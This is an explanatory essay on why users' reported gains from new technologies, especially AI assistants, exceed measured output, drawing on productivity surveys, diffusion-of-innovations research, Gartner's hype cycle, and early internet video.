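# Why Enthusiasm for a New Technology Outruns Its Measured Effect on Output

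## What the gap between enthusiasm and output is

Early adopters of a new technology often report large gains, but these gains often shrink or disappear when someone measures their output. This pattern is old, and it matters most to people who must decide whether to buy a tool, require it or budget around it while its users are still excited. At present, those decisions are mostly about AI tools.

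Suppose a member of a ten-person software team says that a new AI assistant saves her half a day every week, but the release log shows that the team ships about as many features as it did before anyone had the assistant. She may be sincere but remembering the good days. She may really save the half-day and spend it on work that the log doesn't record, or her extra code may sit waiting for a colleague to review it. This quarter's features may also have been harder, and the team might have shipped fewer without the assistant. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from only her estimate of her own hours and a count of the whole team's features.

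### Output, productivity and the two kinds of gain

Output is finished work that someone uses or pays for, such as a feature that customers have or a report that a client has read. Lines of code, messages sent and hours at the desk measure activity, which people count more often because it is easier to count. Productivity is output divided by input, usually hours of work. It can therefore rise while output stays flat, as when a developer ships the same features but starts going home at noon on Fridays.

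A reported gain is the improvement users say a tool gives them. A measured gain is the improvement found by comparing recorded results with and without the tool. The gap is the reported gain minus the measured gain, which makes sense only if both are in the same unit.

Every claim of a gain, reported or measured, rests on a comparison with what would have happened without the tool. "It saves me half a day" means that the same work would have taken half a day longer, but nobody observed that longer version, so the user estimates it from memory. A manager who compares this quarter with last quarter assumes that nothing else changed. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), practitioners estimated how long a task that traditionally takes one working day would take with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images on request. About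 95% perceived a gain, and 47% of the 35 junior respondents said that eight hours would become four. Both the time without the tool and the time with it are estimates.

An invented example shows how far reported and actual savings can differ. Someone works 40 hours a week and uses a tool for tasks that used to take ten of them. She reports that the tool saves her five hours, but timing shows that the tasks still take nine. She also spends an extra half hour later in the week checking the tool's work, which the timing misses, so her actual saving is half an hour.

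| | Hours saved per week | Share of the 40-hour week | Extra output if she fills the time with more of the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her report | 5 | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| The stopwatch | 1 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| After extra checking | 0.5 | 1.25% | 1.3% |

The gap is four and a half hours, four from her misjudging the tool's speed and half an hour from her leaving out the time spent checking. A manager would probably notice 14% more output, but hardly any would notice 1.3%, since a count of shipped features can easily swing by more than that from one quarter to the next. So a team that says it ships no more than before may still have made a small real gain. Even if the tool did all ten hours' work instantly, thirty hours would remain, so output could rise by a third at most.

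### Five ways the gap opens

People who volunteer an opinion about a new tool are seldom typical of those who will end up using it, which is why researchers who study how innovations spread sort adopters into categories, from innovators to laggards. Even among users, the gains are concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a survey of 38,375 American adults, that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week. Those workers account for more than half of all the hours saved, while 55% of workers do not use AI regularly at all. The 9% may be right about their own savings, but anyone who uses their figure to forecast savings for a whole office will greatly overestimate them.

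People can like a tool that saves them little time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 2,691 people doing simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking, with the analysis plans fixed in advance. Participants frequently chose AI even when it was inefficient, and they overestimated the time and effort it saved them. Using AI earlier in the session made them more likely to use it again and reinforced their overestimates. *Beyond the Commit*, a 2026 study of engineers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, found that 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied or very satisfied, yet around 60% put their time savings at less than an hour. Their employer could have learned very little about time saved, let alone output, from satisfaction scores alone.

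The gap also depends on what is counted. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI coding tools had increased their productivity. The logs showed that AI users typed more each month, with a trend of 587 additional characters a month against 75 for non-users, but typing is a measure of activity, and more of it could mean more features or more rework. Surveys can also miss the time that one person's use of AI takes from colleagues. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company's spending on AI, includes a staff survey that handles this better than most. Its 412 respondents could enter a negative number of hours saved if a tool had lost them time. They also said whether they had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and how much time they had lost to it. Without that question, the survey would count one person's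 saved hour in full even if two colleagues together lost an hour deciphering the result.

A comparison can also be unfair without anyone intending it. People use a tool for the tasks that suit it and do the awkward ones by hand, so the tasks done with the tool look quick partly because they were easy. Teams that adopt early may also have been faster already. The usual remedy is a controlled trial, which assigns the tool to people or tasks at random. This removes the distortion, but the result still depends on who takes part. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which the largest gains came from product managers, who decide what a product should do, while product designers, taken on their own, reported no statistically significant saving. Fair experiments on each group alone would have supported opposite decisions about whether to buy the tool.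 The paper also notes that the gains found in trials vary substantially with the setting, the tool and the design of the experiment.

The size of the gap depends on when and at what level one measures output. A tool can speed up a task without increasing what a worker gets done in a week, and a worker can get more done without any change showing in the firm's accounts. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces to payroll records. They found that chatbots saved about 2.8% of working hours, with no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. *The real ROI of AI for knowledge work* (Sumi, 2026) compares this result with the much larger gains from short experimental tasks. Executives look at a higher level still, and Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) also reports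 that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. These findings are consistent with a developer finishing one kind of task in half the time.

These five sources can all occur in the same office. The developer with the spare half-day may be an enthusiast who enjoys the tool, gives it her easiest tasks, measures her work in lines of code and has had it for three weeks.

### When the gap runs the other way

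Sometimes the gap exists because records miss real benefits. A release log doesn't show that features crash less often or that an employee is less tired. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) makes the most developed case for this, using a representative survey of 5,512 Korean workers from May and June 2025. Tools have improved a good deal since then. Workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported working time 3.8% shorter on average. About half reported little or no change, and a small group reported cuts of more than 20%. The survey also asked users to rate their current output against a baseline of 100 for their output before generative AI. There was almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and change in output.

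This is the software team's puzzle on the scale of a country. Suh and Oh's explanation is that workers keep most of the time they save as slack during the working day. People who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs even where their output was flat, so Suh and Oh argue that productivity statistics may understate what the technology is worth to people. The argument is plausible, but the data only partly support it. Time saved and output were both self-reported, and careless answers to either question would push the correlation towards zero even if the two really moved together. Also, 36.1% of users said their output had fallen, and 40.4% of that group attributed the fall to not being used to the tool, which sounds more like learning than slack. Slack is a benefit to the worker, but an employer who paid for the tool in order to ship more may not see it that way.

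Enthusiasts can also be early rather than wrong. MoneyWeek's *The AI boom is on borrowed time* describes how information technology from the 1980s and early 1990s did not raise American productivity until the late 1990s, a delay that puzzled economists and became known as the Solow paradox. For about ten years, the statistics contradicted anyone who had insisted in 1985 that office computers would raise productivity. They also contradicted people who had been enthusiastic about things that never raised it, and nobody could have told the two groups apart from the statistics of the time.

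### Amara's law and the hype cycle

Amara's law, the best-known summary of this pattern, holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reports that nobody is sure when Amara first said it and that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was in circulation by 1965, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" to much the same effect, with one year as the short run and five or ten years as the long one.

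Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) traces the error to two habits. Excited people lose sight of the mundane reasons why a technology changes little at first, and they overlook how its consequences compound over the years. This is a sensible account of how forecasts go wrong, but the law is a weak guide to any particular tool because it gives no dates and can't be proved wrong. If a tool disappoints, one can always say the short run isn't over yet. The law also leaves out the many technologies that didn't last long enough to have a long run.

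In 1995, Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and consulting firm Gartner, drew the first "hype cycle", a curve of expectations over time. After an initial trigger, expectations for a technology climb to a Peak of Inflated Expectations, drop into a Trough of Disillusionment, recover along a Slope of Enlightenment and level off at a Plateau of Productivity. Gartner describes the trough as the stage at which early adopters report performance problems and low returns. Technologies often take three to five years to complete the cycle, "but some fall off along the way."

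Gartner's hype cycle doesn't plot output, so its peak doesn't show when reported gains run furthest ahead of measured ones, though people often read it that way. David Gerard, a system administrator who has written critically about the chart, traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's IT department. Fosdick compared publicity with usefulness, but Gartner's curve keeps only the publicity. Shi and Herniman (2023) point out in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* that users of the model sometimes take the vertical axis as expectation and sometimes as visibility. These can differ, since a technology can get heavy news coverage while few people expect much of it.

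*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) recounts how the investor Michael Mullany looked for a review of Gartner's past hype cycle predictions, found nothing useful, and did one himself. His firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well." Mullany came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle. He argued that people think it does because they remember old predictions as neater than they were and because the technologies that succeeded are still around to be remembered.

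The Economist extended his work in a 2024 column, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, using Gartner's placements and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, only about half ever entered the trough. Railways and the internet fit the curve well. Cloud computing and solar power rose without a bust, while carbon nanotubes and the idea of a 3D printer in every home lost their early excitement and have not recovered. These numbers are rough, and the column itself quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania calling the data "vibe-based". Gartner's analysts decide where each technology sits on the curve, so testing the curve with their placements partly tests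 their opinion.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies with its reports. A later review by Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, lists methodological flaws and oversimplification among the model's limits. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) credits a study of 151 technologies, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen (2020), with showing that most of them pass through all five stages. The study's abstract doesn't report that result. It describes six ways of ranking technologies on Gartner's charts, with augmented reality at the top.

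The hype cycle's rise and fall are better supported by evidence than its recovery. Shi and Herniman report that researchers who analyzed several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels from 2000 to 2008 found signs of hype-cycle dynamics for all three fuels they followed. Excitement followed by disappointment is fairly common. Recovery needs separate evidence, and people who defend a struggling product by saying it is "in the trough" are assuming that it will recover. The Economist estimates that a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover.

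## Who reports first, and which failures they forgive

The excitement on the way up a hype curve comes from a fairly small group, the people who chose to use a technology before there was much evidence about it. Sociologists have studied how these people differ from later users since the 1940s, beginning with corn farmers.

### Hybrid corn and the adopter categories

Hybrid seed corn went on sale in Iowa in the late 1920s. By the usual account, it yielded about 20% more than the varieties farmers already grew and stood up better to drought. But farmers couldn't save seed from the crop for the next year, so they had to keep buying it. Open Textbooks (2016) gives that expense, during the Depression, as a reason for slow adoption. In 1942, the Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station paid the sociologist Bryce Ryan to study how the seed had spread, according to Iowa State University's *Changing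 How We Understand Change*. His assistant Neal Gross interviewed farmers in two communities, Scranton and Grand Junction.

Ryan and Gross (1943), in *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities*, analysed the answers of 259 farmers. About 10% had adopted hybrid seed by 1933, about 40% by 1936, and all but two farmers by 1941. The average farmer first planted it roughly nine years after hearing about it. Most first heard of it from a salesman, but neighbours did more to persuade them. They usually began with a small plot and took another three or four years to switch all their corn land.

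A farmer who planted a few rows of hybrid corn beside his old corn could compare the two at harvest, and so could a neighbour looking over the fence. Someone who hears that an AI assistant saves a colleague half a day can't check the claim with a similar comparison.

Even with corn, early enthusiasm may have run ahead of the evidence. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008), the economic historian Richard Sutch argues that as late as 1936 hybrid seed had no clear economic advantage over the older varieties. He attributes much of the early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it. Many other farmers switched because of droughts in 1934 and 1936. Later hybrids were better, but if Sutch is right, the farmers who praised the seed in 1933 did so before it had a clear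 economic advantage.

Everett Rogers, another Iowa rural sociologist, built a general theory from this study and hundreds like it in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve, and he divided adopters into groups by cutting the curve at the average date and at whole standard deviations (a measure of spread) on either side. Geoffrey Moore, a marketing consultant, later renamed the groups in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991).

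| Rogers's category | Share of adopters | Adoption date | Moore's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average | Technology enthusiasts |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | One to two before | Visionaries |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to one before | Pragmatists |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to one after | Conservatives |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one after | Skeptics |

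Rogers's percentages follow from where he divided the bell curve, though people often quote them as if he had discovered them. They would be the same for any product whose adoption dates form a bell curve. No one can place a person in the table until adoption is nearly over, because the categories depend on how many people eventually adopt the product. If 1,000 people in a firm of 10,000 use a new tool, they are its early adopters if everyone ends up using it. If only 1,500 people ever do, they are most of its users, and their opinions broadly represent those of the whole group. In everyday speech, an "early adopter" is anyone who takes up a technology before most of its eventual users, a much larger group than Rogers's 13.5%.

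His descriptions of the groups are more useful than the percentages. Innovators, in his account, are venturesome, comfortable with uncertainty and willing to accept an occasional setback. They tend to have enough money to absorb the loss when a new idea is unprofitable, and enough technical knowledge to get a complicated thing working. A farmer with 400 acres can easily absorb the loss of a trial plot, while a tenant with 40 may lose his margin for the year. Both might describe the same seed honestly and still disagree about whether it was worth trying.

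Rogers also warned his own field about pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, preferably soon and without changing it. Part of the cause is that the funders of diffusion research often want something to diffuse. The Experiment Station funded Ryan to help spread the next farm innovation. Another part is that researchers can more easily find and interview users of an innovation that succeeded than of one that people abandoned. Rogers gave an example from his own work. In 1954 he interviewed a farmer who refused chemical sprays because they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields, and scored him as a laggard. Decades later he thought the man had been an early organic farmer.

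In Moore's account, enthusiasts like technology for its own sake and will forgive a product that barely works. Visionaries want a leap ahead of their competitors and will put up with bugs to get it. Pragmatists want a modest improvement in something they already do, and they want to hear about it from other pragmatists. Moore thought a company could sell to every visionary it could find and then stall, because pragmatists don't trust the visionaries' word. He called this the chasm. Rogers rejected the idea, arguing that research showed no sharp break between neighbouring categories. Moore drew mostly on his experience with technology companies, and Rogers was probably right about the break. But Moore's observation about bugs doesn't depend on a sharp break, because buyers can differ gradually in how much a failure harms them.

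### How forgiveness changes the average

Tolerance, a user's readiness to accept failures without counting them against the tool, can create a gap between enthusiasm and measured effect even when everyone is honest and remembers every success correctly. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a tool succeeds 70% of the time and saves 30 minutes when it does. When it fails, the user loses 40 minutes on writing the request, reading the result and finding out that it's wrong, and then does the job by hand. Her true average gain per use is

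0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 40 = 21 − 12 = +9 minutes.

Suppose she shrugs off failures and counts each as 10 minutes lost. She then feels that she saves 21 − 3 = 18 minutes per use, twice the real saving. A colleague with the same tool and the same results loses trust in it whenever it fails, so he counts each failure as 80 minutes and feels that he saves 21 − 24 = −3 minutes per use. Over a hundred uses, each of them saves 15 hours, but she would report saving 30 and he would report losing five.

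When users forgive a tool's failures, the gap between its reported and measured benefit is the failure rate multiplied by the difference between the actual loss from each failure and the loss they count. So forgiveness widens the gap most when a tool is unreliable, as new tools usually are.

| Success rate | True average (failure costs 40 minutes) | Forgiving user (counts 10) | Unforgiving user (counts 80) |
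|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | +10 | −25 |
| 60% | +2 | +14 | −14 |
| 70% | +9 | +18 | −3 |
| 90% | +23 | +26 | +19 |

With these savings and losses, the tool breaks even at a success rate of about 57%. The forgiving user feels a gain from any tool that works more than a quarter of the time, so she will sincerely recommend some that waste her time. The unforgiving user feels a gain only above about 73%, so he will reject some that would have helped him. The two users nearly agree about tools that work 90% of the time.

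A user might count 40 lost minutes as 10 because she enjoys tinkering, blames her own instructions, or doesn't think of the time as work. Some of this discount may be fair. If a failure teaches her what to avoid, part of the 40 minutes is training that will raise her success rate later. But if she fails just as often after a year, she is excusing the tool's failures by still calling the lost time training.

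Real surveys show traces of this, although none of them isolates it. Fortune (2025) reported a survey in which 80% of employees said AI had improved their productivity, while 59% said they spent more time wrestling with AI tools than the work itself would have taken. At least 39% must have said both. The answers are compatible, since someone who loses an hour in March can be ahead by June, and the 59% might include people to whom it happened once. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of employees by the software company WalkMe. Its chief executive, Dan Adika, suggested that employees' confidence with AI was unearned, though he has some commercial interest in that view because WalkMe sells software that helps staff use other software.

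Surveys of current users also leave out the people who have quit. Suppose half of a tool's first users are forgiving and half are not, and a survey of them all finds an average perceived gain of 7.5 minutes, close to the true 9. If the unforgiving half then quits because the tool seems to waste their time, a survey of the remaining users finds an average of 18. The tool has not changed, but a manager who saw both surveys might conclude that the staff were learning to use it. Those who stay can also become less tolerant, as viewers of online video did.

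### What early opinion predicts

Researchers have better data on early opinion about consumer products than about tools for work. In *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (2008), Xinxin Li and Lorin Hitt tracked the Amazon ratings of 2,651 books. For about 70% of the books, the average rating declined as more reviews came in. They attribute this to early buyers being people who expected to like the book, such as fans of the author. From sales data, they concluded that later shoppers did not fully correct for this. These shoppers treated the early ratings as a measure of quality, and some who bought the book were disappointed.

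David Godes and José Silva (2012) studied Amazon book ratings, separating the time since a book appeared from the order in which its reviews arrived. Once they controlled for the calendar date of each review, ratings tended to rise with time but fall with order, so each new review was on average a little lower than the one before. They suggest that the more reviews a book has, the less the next shopper resembles the people who wrote them, and the more mistaken purchases people make. The pattern they found over time differs from the earlier study's, but both explanations involve a mismatch between reviewers and readers.

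Early buyers can also mislead if they tend to choose products that fail. In *Harbingers of Failure* (2015), Eric Anderson, Song Lin, Duncan Simester and Catherine Tucker studied a convenience store chain using data on 8,809 new products and more than ten million transactions. They counted a product as a success if the chain still sold it three years after its introduction, and about 40% of the products met that standard. They used one set of products to find customers who repeatedly bought new products that were later dropped, and a separate set to test whether these customers' purchases predicted a product's success or failure.

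When the share of a product's sales that came from "harbingers", customers who tend to buy new products that fail, rose from 25% to 50%, its probability of success fell by 31%. When harbingers bought it three times or more, the probability fell by 56%. Repeat purchases from these customers were a worse sign than single purchases, although a repeat purchase normally counts as the best sign a new product can get, because the buyer has tried it and come back.

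Simester, Tucker and Clair Yang found in 2019 that the habit of buying products that fail extends beyond snacks. Households in some American zip codes tended to buy such products at more than one retailer, and also gave money to congressional candidates who were less likely to win. Nobody seems to have looked for these harbingers of failure among buyers of workplace software. They may not exist there, because whether a payroll system works isn't a matter of personal taste, as liking an iced tea is. Still, heavy use by the first customers may reflect those customers as well as the product, and the number of early customers alone can't separate the two.

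### The first users of ChatGPT

Early adopters of ChatGPT were not all enthusiasts, according to one survey. Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann (2026), in *Who uses general-purpose AI?*, surveyed 344 ChatGPT users in April 2023, about five months after its release. They reduced the answers to 47 items on attitudes, perceptions and use to six dimensions, including usefulness, trust and privacy concerns, and then used a clustering method to group people with similar answers. Cautious Adopters made up 35.5%, AI Enthusiasts 25.6%, Naïve Pragmatists 20.6% and Reserved Explorers 18.3%.

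In the press release for *Beyond the hype* (2026), Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann present their findings as a challenge to the picture of early adopters as tech-savvy people blinded by hype. Of the four groups of early ChatGPT users, only the Enthusiasts were really tech-savvy. The Naïve Pragmatists wanted convenience and results, and trusted AI in ways that might expose them to risk. Members of three groups had significant privacy worries but used ChatGPT anyway, and the Reserved Explorers weren't sure it was useful to them.

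The exact shares deserve little weight, because this kind of clustering returns as many groups as the researchers choose, whether or not people fall into distinct types, and 344 is a small sample for a product that already had more than 100 million users. Gerling and colleagues also measured attitudes, so their data can't show whether the Enthusiasts got more done. Still, if only about a quarter of early users are enthusiasts, a manager who hears nothing but enthusiasm is probably listening to the people who talk most. As a hypothetical example, if each enthusiast posted about the tool five times as often as each other user, enthusiasts would write about 63% of the posts.

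In *GenAI's adoption puzzle* (2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans estimated that between 5% and 15% of people found a use for a chatbot every day, and that at least twice as many knew how to use one but found it useful only about once a week. He thought daily use might grow with time, or that most people might end up using the technology inside other products. He told readers who used five different models daily, hadn't done a Google search all year and had friends just like themselves that "you're in a bubble, for now." Such people's habits may later become common, but they are wrong to assume that their friends' habits are typical now.

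A year earlier, Evans noticed in *The AI summer* that a product's price also affects which users stay to give an opinion. Someone who has bought a $650 smartphone has already decided that it's useful and is unlikely to abandon it, while someone who has spent five minutes on a free website can easily leave. At that time, most people who had tried ChatGPT had used it only once or twice or went back every couple of weeks. Retention figures for an expensive product and a free one aren't comparable, because owners of the expensive one have a reason to keep finding it useful.

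### Reasons to say that a tool helped

The owner of the $650 phone had sunk money into it, and sunk effort can work the same way. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some college women go through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group, and gave others a mild one or none. All of them then listened to the same deliberately dull discussion, and the women who had gone through the embarrassing initiation rated it highest. A worker who has spent three weekends setting up a new tool is in a similar position. In 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found a related effect with flat-pack furniture. People who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, while people given an identical ready-made box bid 48 cents. Neither experiment involved software, but the second suggests that people may overvalue workflows they built themselves.

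Reputation is another reason. In Rogers's account, early adopters in his narrower sense are the people whose neighbours ask them for advice, and they keep that position by choosing well. An early adopter who has persuaded half her department to switch can't easily say four months later that the old way was faster. She may not notice that she's avoiding saying it, so asking her to be honest won't help much.

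Employers also hear exaggerated accounts from their own staff. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026), published by TechRadar in November, reported that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them. The firmest figures available cover exaggerated use or expertise instead. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that the workforce analytics firm Visier surveyed 1,000 American workers and found that 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders. Visier's head of research said this was more likely where employers had set mandates or where staff felt that their use of AI affected how bosses judged them. In Canada, 32% of workers made a similar admission to the pollster Ipsos, and 75% graded their own skills at C or lower, according to *A third of Canadian workers admit they overstate their AI skills* in Benefits and Pensions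 Monitor.

Exaggerating use leads to exaggerating benefit, because a worker who has told her manager that she uses the assistant all day can hardly add that it saves her nothing. The size of the problem is uncertain, partly because people who lie to their managers may not be fully honest with pollsters. WalkMe's survey, a month before Visier's, found that workers had largely stopped faking expertise, though differences in wording probably explain much of the disagreement between the two.

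Usage logs are better evidence than what employees admit to, and *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses them. A large medical-device company told about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. Many more people tried the assistant for the first time, but monthly counts bunched at 200, and 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The company then revised the incentives and cut the target to 100, branch by branch, so the researchers could compare branches that had changed with branches that hadn't yet. Queries fell by 30%. Repeated or unrelated queries made up about 90% of the fall, and the change in other queries was too small to distinguish from zero.

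Sales staff in those branches sold 7% more per month after the change. The obvious explanation is that they stopped wasting time on pointless queries, but the company changed the incentives along with the target, so the lower target may not account for the whole gain. Either way, use fell while sales rose, so an executive who judged success by query counts would have seen the better policy as a setback.

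Social pressure can also push reports down. In an experiment by the software company Atlassian, 961 American knowledge workers judged identical pieces of writing. When they learned that AI had helped, they rated the writer as lazier and less principled, and they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend her. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. Employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. So the same worker has a reason to talk up AI to the executive who bought the licences and a reason to keep quiet about it to the supervisor who reads her reports. Anyone surveying her needs to know which of them she thinks will see her answers.

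Earlier office tools caused the same problem. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about office work, says that email, Slack and video calls had already led workers to vastly underestimate the time they lost switching between tools. He calls the display of busyness "pseudo-productivity". His observation suggests that the problem won't go away when AI stops being new.

### Lead users

The case for listening to early adopters is stronger than all this implies. Eric von Hippel of MIT found in the 1970s that users, rather than manufacturers, had developed most of the important innovations in certain scientific instruments. In 1986 he described the users worth finding, whom he called lead users. They face a need months or years before many others do, and they stand to gain a lot from a solution. One example might be a surgeon who adapts a camera because she can't otherwise see what she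 is cutting. Liking new things isn't part of the definition, so someone who owns every new camera may not be a lead user.

Glen Urban and von Hippel tested the idea in 1988 on software for designing circuit boards. They identified lead users, worked with some of them on a concept for a new product, and showed it to a broader sample of users, who strongly preferred it to the alternatives. In a 2002 study, Gary Lilien and colleagues compared five product ideas from lead-user projects at the manufacturer 3M with 42 from the company's ordinary methods. The average lead-user idea had forecast sales of $146 million in its fifth year, more than eight times the figure for the others. That often-quoted number is a forecast by people inside the company, so it is also an early report from people with a stake in the outcome.

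An enthusiast who is good with a tool may also be reporting her own savings accurately. If long practice has brought her success rate with the invented tool to 90%, she saves 23 minutes per use, and if she reports 23, her gap is zero. A colleague starting out at 60% would save two minutes, so a manager who multiplies the enthusiast's figure by the size of the department will badly overestimate the total savings. Training might narrow the difference. Gerling, the first author of the ChatGPT typology, says that using AI feels intuitive but that mastering it takes exploration and experiment. That gives some hope to slow starters who are willing to put in the hours, though many won't be.

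So an early adopter may be an excellent guide to what a tool is good for, even if a poor one to how much it will save other people. "I use it to check the wiring diagrams against the parts list" is more useful than "I'm twice as fast" because someone else can try the same check. However, von Hippel's method has the same weakness as Rogers's categories. Researchers have to know the trend to identify a user who is ahead of it, and an unusual need looks very much like an early one until it becomes clear whether other people will share it.

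### Questions to put to an early report

Most early reports are remarks at lunch or posts online, and asking a few questions improves them a good deal. The questions work better in conversation than on a form.

- What exactly do you use it for? Ask for the last three jobs. A specific job that others in the office also do is the most valuable thing an early user can supply.
- How many of your last ten attempts did you throw away, and how long did the worst one take? People can often recall a recent failure in minutes when they can't estimate an average. Put those minutes into the arithmetic above in place of whatever the user feels the failure cost.
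- Who started when you did and has since stopped? If nobody knows, find out before reading any survey of current users.
- How long did it take you to get good at it, and were those evenings at home? An employer will have to pay for the same hours if everyone else is to learn.
- Did you choose it, build part of it or recommend it to other people? A yes is no reason to ignore the answer. It's a reason to find a second user who did none of those things.
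- Does anyone count how much you use it, and will your manager see what you tell me?
- What would make you give it up? Someone who has thought about this can usually name a price or a kind of mistake. If no failure would count against the tool, the user's praise can't tell a buyer much about how often it fails.

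## What early users of online video and music downloads put up with

In 1997, most people who used the internet at home connected through a telephone modem running at about 28.8 kilobits per second (kbps). How well online video worked can be worked out from that speed without relying on users' opinions, so what early users felt can be compared with what they received.

### Video over a modem

RealVideo, which the Seattle company Progressive Networks announced in February 1997, let people watch a video while it was still arriving. Without such streaming software, they had to download the whole file first, which could take up to an hour, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Streaming Video*.

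A clip made for a 28.8 modem typically ran at 20 kbps. Wang, Claypool and Zuo explain in *An Empirical Study of RealVideo Performance Across the Internet* that bandwidth was allotted to the sound first. Speech needed about 5 kbps, which left 15 for the picture, while music needed about 11, which left only 9. In Hawaii Weblog's *Flashback*, a father recalls shrinking clips of his baby daughter to 160 by 120 pixels, about two inches by one and a half. An uncompressed full-colour frame of that size is about 461 kilobits and would take 51 seconds to arrive at 9 kbps. To show three frames a second, the software had to compress each one to less than 1/150 of its original size. Video compression does this by discarding detail and sending mainly what has changed since the last frame, so a lecture, with little movement, looked much better than a rock concert.

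Film runs at 24 frames a second, and most people see 15 as fairly smooth. Below three, a video looks like a series of still pictures. In June 2001, four years after RealVideo's launch, Wang and colleagues had 63 volunteers in 12 countries play 2,855 clips through a program that recorded the frame rate. More than half of the clips that came through 56 kbps modems ran below three frames a second, and fewer than 10% reached 15.

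The player also stored some video before it began playing, which users came to know as buffering. In one example charted by Wang and colleagues, it collected data for 13 seconds before showing anything. A buffer of that size covers a brief interruption in the connection but not a steady shortfall. Suppose a clip needs 20 kbps and the line delivers 16. Thirteen seconds of stored video is 260 kilobits, and the player uses 4 kilobits a second more than it receives, so the buffer is empty after 65 seconds. RealPlayer would then freeze for up to 20 seconds while it refilled the buffer.

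Some people were still thrilled. In February 1997, someone sent a message to a Georgia Tech mailing list with the heading "Streaming Video - OVER A 28.8 MODEM!!!" The writer had watched a system called VXtreme and thought it "VERY good" at more than 15 frames a second, though short of television quality. However, the writer had watched it on a PC in a university laboratory, which probably had a much faster connection than the modem in the heading. Ammar (1997) replied and recommended a rival system, RealVideo, whose clip of Gorbachev speaking on Germany seemed to work well at 20 kbps. A speech is about the easiest kind of video to send, because the speaker hardly moves and the sound needs little data.

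In October 1997, the columnist H.B. Koplowitz watched a live press conference from the Russian space station Mir. Koplowitz (1997), in *Streaming Video 10/16/1997*, called the picture "tiny, blurred and jerky" and said that the sound faded in and out, but he was delighted that a modest home computer could show a feed from space at all. He also taught his readers a trick for closing the web browser so that the video wouldn't use up the computer's memory, and he evidently didn't count that work against the software. A trade reviewer in Route Fifty's *RealVideo tries its hand at videoconferencing* (1997) wrote that the picture wouldn't impress anyone, but that on a slow connection the quality was better than one might expect. *Real Networks*, a chapter in a later guide to video compression, recalls that "we were all astonished" by these jerky, postage-stamp-sized pictures, but plenty of people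 were not.

### The Bowie webcast

David Bowie had reason to think his fans would put up with a modem connection. In 1996 he released the single "Telling Lies" only on the internet, and his publicists counted 300,000 registered downloads. On 24 September 1997 they invited fans around the world to his first live webcast, in *David Bowie Sets His First-ever Live Cybercast Performance Wednesday October 1*. The concert, at the Orpheum Theatre in Boston, was to be streamed in RealVideo and two competing formats, with a fan chat beforehand and two repeats the next day for Europe and Japan. On stage, Bowie greeted the "Internet people" and joked that there was only one of them.

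In *The Age of Buffering*, MacManus quotes viewers' posts on the Bowie newsgroup, a public discussion board. One fan with all the right hardware and software got "garbled pictures frame-by-frame". Another, on an office-style Ethernet connection, saw about three frames a second at best. A third, who had a cable modem, called the event "mostly unwatchable/unlistenable". Someone on a university line about fifty times as fast as a home modem ended up minimising the picture and just listening.

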